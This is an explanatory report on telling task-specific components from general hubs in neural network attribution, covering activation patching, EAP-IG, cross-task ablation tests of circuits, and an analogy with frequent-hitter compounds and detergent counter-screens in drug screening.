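# Telling task-specific components from general hubs in neural network attribution

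## What attribution scores measure and why some components always score high

Attribution gives each part of a neural network a score that estimates how much some behaviour depends on that part. The behaviour might be adding two-digit numbers, refusing a harmful request or choosing the right form of a verb. A language model has hundreds of large parts and hundreds of thousands of small ones, too many to examine by hand, so researchers use the scores to choose which ones to study. Attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

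When researchers repeat attribution on a second task, some components score near the top again, and they do so on a third task with no evident connection to the first two. A hub is a component that scores high on most or all tasks tested, whatever the reason. A task-specific component is one whose removal harms one task much more than the others. The way researchers compute attribution scores explains why a score for a single task cannot distinguish the two.

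### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that later work on circuits generally adopts. At each token position there is a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's own list of numbers. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. No layer overwrites the stream, though a layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

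$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and researchers credit it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Because everything adds, each head or block contributes one term to a sum, and an experimenter can alter that term alone and watch what follows.

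An MLP block can be divided further into neurons, each of which adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models of up to four billion parameters, which had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Another small unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to rewrite the first model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each entry in that dictionary is an SAE latent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found latents no better than neurons for locating the variables a task depends on. In this report, "component" means any unit an experimenter can score and alter separately,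 whether a head, an MLP block, a neuron or an SAE latent.

### Ablation and activation patching

Take the phrase "The keys on the cabinet". A competent model prefers to continue with "are" over "is". Which components are responsible?

The crudest test is ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's output with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and checks whether the preference for "are" remains. If it does not, the model needed the component. But ablation removes everything the component was doing on that prompt, including work unrelated to singular and plural.

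Activation patching is narrower because it measures only the effect of differences between two inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The experimenter runs the model on both phrases and stores the activations, then runs the plural phrase again with one component's activation copied in from the singular run. If the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is" drops, the component carried information that affects the choice of verb. The two phrases are otherwise almost identical, and a component with the same activation on both scores zero.

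One can also copy an activation in the other direction, from the plural run into the singular one, to test whether it alone is enough to bring "are" back. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda regards showing that an activation is sufficient as much stronger evidence than showing that a component matters. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the noun's number, either may be sufficient and neither may be necessary, so a low score under ablation does not prove that a component plays no role.

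Researchers use these scores to assemble a circuit, the set of components and connections that a method identifies as responsible for a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still produces "are" when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the singular run. Faithfulness is a demanding test, but it covers only one task, so a faithful circuit could also support every other task the model performs.

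### The gradient shortcut

Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, or for each connection in a more detailed analysis, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Nanda's attribution patching instead estimates the effects of patching from gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the activation's values in the two runs estimates the effect of patching that activation. One backward pass yields all the gradients, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component. For patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold.

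The estimate treats a curve as a straight line, and it fails where the curve happens to be flat at the point of measurement. A component can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero on the clean input, because the output has already saturated. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points on the path between the two inputs. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. The original scores connections. In the version that Li and Subramani use for components, the score of component $c$ is

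$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the corrupted input, $z$ and $z'$ are their token embeddings, $a_c$ is the component's activation, $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually 5. The blended inputs along the path are embeddings that don't correspond to any actual sentence.

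Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the gradient at the five points, starting from the corrupted end, is 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, and that it is 0 at the clean input itself. Then:

- gradient at the clean input only: (1 − 3) × 0 = 0
- gradient averaged along the path: (1 − 3) × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = −0.6

The simple method would dismiss the component. EAP-IG estimates that replacing its activation lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.6.

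*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the method needs a corrupted input aligned with each clean one, which is hard to write for many behaviours. Still, attribution methods were among the best when Mueller and colleagues compared ways of locating circuits. The scores are therefore useful, but what we can conclude from them is a separate question.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that a task depends on a component, but not that the component is specific to that task. A component can also score high because many tasks depend on it, just as cutting the power to an office stops the payroll along with everything else that runs on electricity.

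Patching with two similar prompts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An early MLP block that puts every incoming token into usable form will respond differently to "keys" and "key", and to "47" and "63", so it can score high on both verb agreement and addition. Li and Subramani found that circuits built from heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily even between tasks as different as addition and school science questions. A component could score high everywhere for at least four reasons, which call for different responses.

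A component may score high on every task because it does something that every computation requires. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits of all six tasks they studied. Fourteen were MLP blocks. They did not analyse these blocks, but suggest that they perform general functions such as storing knowledge, mapping tokens into a useful space and adjusting information about position. The other three were attention heads, one of which is an attention sink, meaning that it directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, 7.9 times as much as to the body of the prompt. Such a component should keep scoring high on any task added to the comparison, including ordinary text prediction, and removing it should damage performance on all of them. A researcher explaining how the model picks "are" can reasonably leave the component out, but intervening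 on it will affect far more than verbs.

A component may instead perform a subroutine that several tasks share. Indirect object identification is the task of naming the recipient at the end of a sentence such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed the menu to", where the right answer is "Mary". Li and Subramani cite *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which found that GPT-2 Medium reuses most of the circuit for this task, with 78% of its attention heads in common, when it answers questions about the colours of objects. A shared component of this kind should score high on tasks that use the subroutine and low on tasks that do not, but a researcher who tests only tasks that use it will mistake it for general machinery. It is a real mechanism, so it makes sense to keep it and attribute it to the family of tasks rather than to one task. Li and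 Subramani also warn that two tasks may share a component merely because every task needs it, in which case the overlap is no evidence that they share an algorithm.

Other components do several unrelated jobs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to distinct concepts and affects behaviour connected with each. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the famous example of a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each feature one of these directions if it tolerates some interference between features, and each neuron then takes part in many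 features. Dimensions are certainly scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the residual stream halfway up a 50-layer transformer has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions.

Researchers dispute how far superposition explains real language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Cammarata argues that the field misread its original evidence, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse units that can usually be described briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of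 sampled cases. One of their neurons is active when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases, which makes it a very small shared subroutine.

This dispute matters less for whole MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without sharing any neurons, with or without superposition. If that is why a block scores high everywhere, scoring its neurons separately should show that some matter for arithmetic and others for verbs. The remedy is to split the block, since discarding it would also discard the task-specific neurons. Splitting takes more work in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions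 nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Finally, the scoring method may inflate a component's score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation does damage. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To isolate it as far as possible, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least harm. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the loss for the median component was then 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from substituting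 the component's average output. Most of the loss from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zero value itself, not from the missing information.

A component that adds nearly the same large vector on every prompt carries almost no information about any of them, but zeroing it disturbs later layers on all of them, which could make it look like a hub. Its score should fall sharply if its output is replaced with its average instead. Gradient methods can also distort scores. Nanda found the linear estimate decent for small activations, such as the outputs of heads, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Li and Subramani scored the same components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which modifies the gradient calculation, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly (0.36 on average). In the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG produced circuits that were 93.5%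 and 98.5% MLP blocks. Some of what looks like a property of the network may therefore come from the scoring method, and scoring again with a different method can help check this. However, zeroing probably doesn't account for all of the high scores. When Li and Subramani replaced zeros with averages, the accuracy losses for circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with the losses from zeroing, though both kinds of ablation could still overstate the damage.

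One MLP block can fit several of these descriptions at once. Some of its neurons can perform a general function and others a narrow one, while zeroing the block exaggerates its score. It makes sense to check the scoring first, because scoring again takes little compute and there is no point in explaining why every task depends on a component until it is clear that they all do.

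## Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

A researcher who has found a circuit for addition can ablate it and then give the model a different task. If the model also starts failing science questions, the circuit contains components that the model needs for those questions. The test takes little work once the circuits exist, and it is worth running before interpreting the components, because it may show that most of them are not specific to addition.

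Li and Subramani ran this test on six tasks in five models. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned variant, and Qwen3-4B. The figures here are from the October 2026 revision unless otherwise stated. The first version, from May, covered seven models and took the gradient only at the clean input.

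### Building a circuit from single examples

Circuit studies usually average attribution scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring parts of the model. This always yields a circuit, even if the examples have little in common. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed equal shares of addition problems and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance when every connection carries corrupted activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as circuits found on each task alone. Yet only 28% of its connections occurred in both single-task circuits, which suggests that a faithful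 circuit can combine two different mechanisms.

Li and Subramani score the components on one example at a time, and keep the top K% as that example's circuit. The task circuit contains the components that recur in at least P% of the examples:

$$S_P(T) = \{\,c : c \text{ is in the top } K\% \text{ for at least } P\% \text{ of the examples of } T\,\}$$

Their main results use K = 10 and P = 50. They measure consistency as reuse within the task, which is the size of the task circuit divided by the size of one example's circuit. Consistency does not show whether a component is specific to the task, since a component can recur on every addition problem because it is needed for addition or because it is needed for all text.

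Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are very consistent across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, reuse is between 91% and 100% on every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, an example's circuit has 70 components and the task circuits have roughly 55 to 62. Neuron circuits are much less consistent. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B is 9.4%, so over 90% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit don't recur often enough to count as reused.

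The consensus step can also discard the mechanism. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents, 256 latents passed the threshold for indirect object identification, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ between examples. Size may explain part of the difference, since each example's own circuit has more than a thousand latents. Either way, we learn little about a task from a consensus circuit that can be ablated without harming performance, so there is no point in testing that circuit for specificity.

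### Necessity and the specificity gap

A large enough ablation will break anything, so the damage needs a control. Let $A_T$ be the model's accuracy on task $T$, let $A_T(S)$ be its accuracy after the experimenter zeroes the set $S$, and let $R$ be a random set matched in size to the task's circuit $S_T$. Necessity is the extra damage that the circuit does compared with the random set, as a share of the original accuracy:

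$$\nu_T = \frac{A_T(R) - A_T(S_T)}{A_T}$$

The specificity gap replaces the random set with the circuits of the other five tasks. It is the accuracy a task loses when the experimenter ablates its own circuit, minus the average it loses when the experimenter ablates the others:

$$\sigma_T = \big(A_T - A_T(S_T)\big) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{T' \neq T}\big(A_T - A_T(S_{T'})\big)$$

Li and Subramani obtained the following values, averaged over models and tasks. RelP is relevance patching, and the gaps are in percentage points of accuracy.

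| Units and scoring method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main finding is in the first row. Zeroing a task's own heads and blocks removes much of its accuracy, but so does zeroing another task's, by almost exactly the same amount. A researcher who looked only at the necessity of 0.56 would have concluded that the method had found the task's circuit.

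RelP's apparent advantage, an average gap of 5.4 points, comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7. In the other three models, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP's component circuits also have a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them does little more harm than removing random components. A gap near zero can mean that every task needs the circuit or that no task does, and necessity distinguishes the two cases. The same ambiguity affects single tasks. Gemma 2 2B gets 51% on Boolean questions with two possible answers. Because this is about chance, an ablation has no real accuracy to remove, and the model's gap of about zero on that task is uninformative.

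For neurons, the gap between ablating a task's own components and ablating another task's is large under both scoring methods. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neurons for addition removes all of the model's accuracy at addition. For CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, ablating a task's own neurons removes 55% to 72% of its accuracy. Ablating another task's neurons removes 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, so a good deal of the damage is general even for neurons.

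The specificity gap does not correct for circuit size, which varies widely among neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors has about 6,900. The ARC gap is more impressive given its circuit's small size, because ablating the other tasks' larger circuits does less harm. The CopyColors gap is harder to trust, because its circuit is by far the largest of the six, and ablating it would probably do more damage than ablating the others even if its neurons were chosen at random. It would help to ablate a random set of neurons matched in size to each circuit, and subtract the resulting damage from that circuit's damage before computing the gap.

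SAE latents gave nearly the same result as neurons. Li and Subramani tested them only in Gemma 2 2B, for which public autoencoders exist, and expressed the gap as a share of each task's baseline accuracy. The gap was 28.3% for latents, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. Latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 units against 2,242, and their reuse was higher, at 17.3%. Most of that increase came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The autoencoders leave 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the ablation holds this remainder fixed. Any part of a mechanism in the remainder survives the ablation, so the measured damage from ablating latents may be an underestimate.

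Some independent evidence supports specificity at the level of neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) restored neurons instead of removing them. It tested 2,000 neurons located for one instruction-following task on six tasks, and recovery was usually strongest on the task the neurons came from.

The pattern is fairly robust to the settings. It holds under mean ablation (last column of the table). Li and Subramani also varied K from 1% to 30%. From K = 5% upwards, the gaps for heads and blocks are near zero, apart from a few Gemma results. The average gap for neurons shrinks as the circuit grows, from 29.4 points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30% under EAP-IG, as one would expect if the specific neurons rank near the top and a longer list mostly adds general ones. At K = 1%, where a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B has only seven components, the circuit for addition is specific in most models even for heads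 and blocks. Anyone running this test should therefore try several circuit sizes, because a small specific part can go undetected in a large circuit made up mostly of general components.

### Overlap between circuits

The gap is near zero for heads and blocks because circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same components. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. At the neuron level, overlap is at most 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it is 0.35 to 0.56.

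Some of this overlap is unavoidable because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and usually at least 20 of the 24 components in its 10% circuit are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, an overlap of 0.69, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification are identical, so ablating one is the same as ablating the other. The Llama and Qwen models provide better evidence because they have 700 and 1,188 components, so their circuits can differ far more. Their gaps under EAP-IG are still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

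The scoring method affects which heads and blocks end up in a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Differences between an EAP-IG circuit for addition and a RelP circuit for verb agreement may therefore have little to do with the tasks. A component may also appear in every EAP-IG circuit because of a bias in EAP-IG's scoring. However, ablating EAP-IG's components does much more damage than ablating random ones, while ablating RelP's does barely more. The recurring EAP-IG components therefore matter to the model under ablation, even if a scoring bias helped select them.

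The 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B include half of the model's MLP blocks. Six random sets of the same sizes would almost certainly have no component in common. To examine the three attention heads among the 17, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head directed its attention from the last token:

- Head 10 in layer 4, the attention sink, puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text.
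- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between that marker (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). In the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about nine in ten heads do.
- Head 18 in layer 15 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the model's heads. It attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in indirect object identification.

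A general head can still be useful. The last of these heads seems to fetch whatever the current question is about, which helps with more than one task. Attention patterns show only where a head reads from, so we can only guess what these heads contribute until someone alters their outputs.

A circuit can still contain a small task-specific part alongside the components it shares with other circuits. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani split the two circuits into a shared core, the components found only in the target task's circuit, and those found only in its partner's, then ablated each group separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares an average of 26 components with a partner's circuit and has 31 of its own. The clearest ablation results come from the first version of the study. Ablating the shared core removed about 97% of accuracy on addition and about 38% on the other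 tasks. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on the others. For ARC Challenge, ablating the core harmed the target and the other tasks almost equally (37% and 35%), and the task-only components were much less selective than those for addition. Addition therefore has dedicated heads or blocks that the overall gap hides, so the split is worth doing even after a circuit has failed the cross-task test.

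### A shared algorithm or a general need

Li and Subramani argue that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap about as much as circuits for related ones, and they attribute this to MLP blocks. Earlier researchers tended to welcome overlap, because shared heads might mean that the model solves two tasks in the same way and that an explanation of one carries over to the other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick interpreted the 78% overlap between indirect object identification and coloured objects this way in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

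The objection applies only in part. Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads for these two tasks, so MLP blocks cannot have produced the 78% overlap. They also checked two less similar tasks. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year shared 17% and 22% of its components with the two original circuits, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared 25%. These two circuits rely heavily on MLP blocks, which the original circuits leave out, so the comparison is not quite even. It still suggests that the 78% overlap reflects more than a general need for the same heads.

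The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. In indirect object identification, inhibition heads steer later "mover" heads away from one name, and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. On the coloured objects task, GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model is right only 49.6% of the time. When the experimenters forced these heads, and one head that demotes whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This gain is not so remarkable in itself, since the experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong. But the mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The account of the first task predicted this downstream change, which a general need for these heads would not.

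Overlap between circuits, whether high or low, is a poor guide to whether they are task-specific. Circuits can differ and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five small models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but each also worked on the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect differences, as it did in small transformers that had learned two separate rules. Low reuse among neurons might also occur because different examples use interchangeable neurons, though Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test units that small. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches on different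 relations also returned different sets of heads, but the sets had a common part that worked across relations.

A circuit can also overlap substantially with another and still fail at the other's task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small model on ten string-editing operations and compared circuits at the level of individual activations. Most pairs overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for appending and prepending one string to another had the highest overlap, 0.46. They then ablated everything outside one circuit and tested the model on the other operation. The prepend circuit got 64% of append problems right, but the append circuit got no prepend problems right. Such asymmetry may arise when one operation includes another, which would explain why the repeat circuit can copy a string but the copy circuit cannot repeat one. But the prepend circuit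 is also the largest of the ten, with 39% of all activations, and a large circuit may succeed on other operations just because it leaves so much of the model in place.

This keep-only test measures whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, while ablation measures whether it is necessary. Using both distinguishes shared general machinery from a shared algorithm better than overlap does. If two tasks need the same general machinery, removing it should harm both, but keeping one task's circuit should not be enough to perform the other. If they use the same algorithm, keeping one task's circuit should recover much of the performance on the other. Rai and colleagues' keep-only results fit the first case. With 5% of connections kept, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani,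 since a component can be necessary for every task without being sufficient for any. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also used the keep-only test and found a similarity among grammatical tasks that overlap had not shown.

The test should keep only the connections in the circuit. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points in the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The test also needs a baseline from within the task, because a circuit that fails on another task may also fail on a reworded version of its own. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. The score of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about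 the eighth. Overlap between the circuits hardly predicted the outcome, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both.

More direct evidence comes from moving an intermediate result from one task to another. In "What did the chef cook?", the word "what" stands in for the missing object of "cook", which linguists call a filler-gap dependency. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) located the mechanism for this relation in one kind of sentence, transferred it to another kind and found, across a range of constructions, that the model then behaved as if the second sentence had a gap. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which summarises this work on seven constructions in Pythia-6.9B, reports that transfer ran mainly from frequent constructions such as questions to rarer ones. A component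 that every sentence needs would not produce this result, because the experiment changes a particular piece of information and tests for a particular predicted change in behaviour.

Even a successful transfer can mislead if both tasks require the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for its own experiments, in which heads selected on symbolic problems also affected problems in ordinary language. Both kinds of problem called for yes or no, so the heads might weigh evidence in both or just help produce those two words. Similarly, three of the six tasks in Li and Subramani's panel are multiple-choice, and under RelP the CopyColors circuit overlaps with the ARC circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, although matching an object to its colour has little to do with school science. Asking the same science questions with free-form answers would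 show how much of that overlap comes from choosing a letter.

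## How drug screening handles compounds that hit every assay

Drug chemists have dealt with their own version of hubs since at least the late 1990s. When they test a large library of compounds against one target, usually a protein involved in a disease, some of the compounds that look active also look active in many unrelated assays (tests for one biological effect). These compounds are called frequent hitters. They are like hubs in attribution, with compounds in place of components and assays in place of tasks. Most frequent hitters waste the time of the chemists who follow them up, but a few are valuable, and chemists have argued for two decades about how to tell the two kinds apart.

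High-throughput screening can test tens of thousands of compounds a day (Stork, 2021, *Machine Learning Models for the Prediction of Frequent Hitters*), and this scale makes the problem unavoidable. Robots dispense the compounds into small wells with the target and reagents, and an instrument reads a signal from each well, such as its colour or the light it gives off. A quick primary screen picks out the initial hits. Confirmatory assays then test them at several concentrations, which gives a dose-response curve and an IC50, the concentration at which the compound halves the target's activity.

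Most compounds rarely hit. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* calculated hit rates for 327,532 compounds, each with results from more than 257 assays, and found a median of 0.4%. But 12.7% of the compounds hit in more than 1.8% of their assays, and 93.1% of those were also active in confirmatory assays. Repeating a measurement therefore does little to remove frequent hitters. If the confirmatory assay uses the same chemistry and kind of signal, an artefact will recur as reliably as a real effect.

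### Four causes of frequent hitting

The most common cause took years to identify. Shoichet (2006), in *Screening in a spirit haunted world*, describes how his group looked for inhibitors of beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, and found compounds that also inhibited several unrelated enzymes. Extra enzyme should make little difference to an ordinary inhibitor, which binds its target one to one and is usually present in large excess, but adding ten times as much made these compounds far weaker. The measurements implied thousands of inhibitor molecules for each enzyme molecule. Electron microscopy and light scattering then showed that the compounds clumped into particles about 200 nanometres across, up to a hundred times the size of the enzymes, and that the enzymes stuck to them. Chemists call such compounds aggregators. Many of them are chemically unrelated, which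 is why nobody had recognised them as a group.

Other compounds form permanent bonds with many proteins, capture metal ions, or set off reactions that damage whatever is nearby. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* adds that a class of compounds can get a bad reputation just because its samples tend to contain reactive impurities.

A compound can also interfere with the readout without affecting the target. If an assay measures fluorescence, a compound that glows or absorbs light will change the reading. Many assays use luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and a compound that inhibits luciferase will register in all of them.

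Finally, some compounds really do bind specifically to many targets. Stork points out that these compounds often share a core structure that fits several binding sites, and can be particularly useful to chemists who want one drug to act on several proteins or want new uses for an old drug. Inhibitors of kinases, a large family of similar enzymes, are one example, and chemists have special selectivity indices for grading them. But a compound can appear to hit many targets for more than one reason. Shoichet's group took 15 much-studied kinase inhibitors that were already known to act on several kinases and tested them on three enzymes that are not kinases. Eight inhibited those as well, and all eight formed particles.

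These causes have rough equivalents in a network. Aggregation and readout interference resemble an attribution score that the ablation itself inflates, since both arise from how the experimenter runs the test. A reactive compound does disable the target, but it would disable almost any protein, much as removing an early MLP block harms every task. A compound that binds several proteins specifically is more like an attention head that performs the same subroutine in several tasks.

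### The detergent test

A counter-screen is a second test designed to expose hits produced by an unwanted mechanism. For aggregators the standard one uses detergent, because a small amount of it breaks up the particles but should not stop a single molecule from binding to an enzyme. *Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors* gives a typical procedure:

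1. Mix each compound, at a concentration of 10 micromolar, with beta-lactamase in two sets of wells. Add 0.01% of the detergent Triton X-100 to one set.
2. Wait five minutes, then add nitrocefin, which changes colour when the enzyme cuts it.
3. Measure the colour for five minutes and express the speed of the reaction as a percentage of the speed in wells without any compound.
4. Classify the compound as an aggregator if the detergent changes the enzyme's activity by more than 30% and the change is statistically significant.

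For example, a compound is an aggregator if it cuts the enzyme's activity to 20% without detergent but only to 95% with detergent. If activity is 20% both with and without detergent, the compound passes this test, though it might still be reactive. The experimenters also included rottlerin, a known aggregator, to check that the test could detect one, and two compounds known not to aggregate, to check that it did not flag everything.

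Shoichet's group applied the same idea to an entire library. In *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007), they tested 70,563 molecules against beta-lactamase, each at seven or more concentrations, and found 1,274 inhibitors. Detergent abolished or weakened the effect of 1,204 of them. The group bought 31 molecules separately and retested them by hand, confirming the classification of 29. In *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008), they identified the causes of the other 70 hits using mass spectrometry, crystallography and further counter-screens.

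| Explanation of the hit | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Aggregator, sensitive to detergent | 1,204 |
| Beta-lactam, which bonds to the enzyme | 25 |
| Reactive compound that bonds to many proteins | 12 |
| Aggregator after all, or not reproducible | 33 |
| Specific inhibitor that binds reversibly | 0 |

The chemists hoped to find compounds of the last kind but found none. The only genuine hits were the 25 beta-lactams, about 2% of the total. These belong to the same family as penicillin, so their effect on this enzyme was not a new finding. They also work by reacting with the enzyme, so a filter that removed every reactive compound from the library would have removed the only genuine hits along with the 12 indiscriminate inhibitors.

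The screen's hits were mostly artefacts, and it also missed some real inhibitors. The group used a computer model of how molecules fit into the enzyme to choose 16 compounds from the same library, and tested them at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray structures showed that they bound to the enzyme as the model had predicted. A ranking of neural network components by attribution score is likely to contain both kinds of error, with general hubs ranked high and some weak but task-specific components left out.

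The detergent test is informative because detergent breaks up aggregates but should leave ordinary binding intact. Repeating a zero ablation with the component's average output in place of zero follows the same logic. Shoichet calls the detergent test fairly reliable, but warns that few if any such tests are decisive alone. He also recommends checking whether adding enzyme weakens the inhibition, whether the compound still inhibits after a centrifuge has removed any particles, and whether the particles can be seen directly. An unusually steep dose-response curve is a warning sign, but the large screen showed that it is unreliable.

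Aggregation also depends on concentration. When Shoichet's group tested 298 drug-like molecules chosen at random, 19% behaved as aggregators at 30 micromolar but only 1.4% did at 5 micromolar. Even approved drugs can aggregate at high concentrations. Of more than 50 that the group tested, seven inhibited three unrelated enzymes at concentrations about a thousand times higher than those at which they act on their intended targets. The specificity of Li and Subramani's addition circuits similarly depended on circuit size. A label such as "hub" or "frequent hitter" is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it holds.

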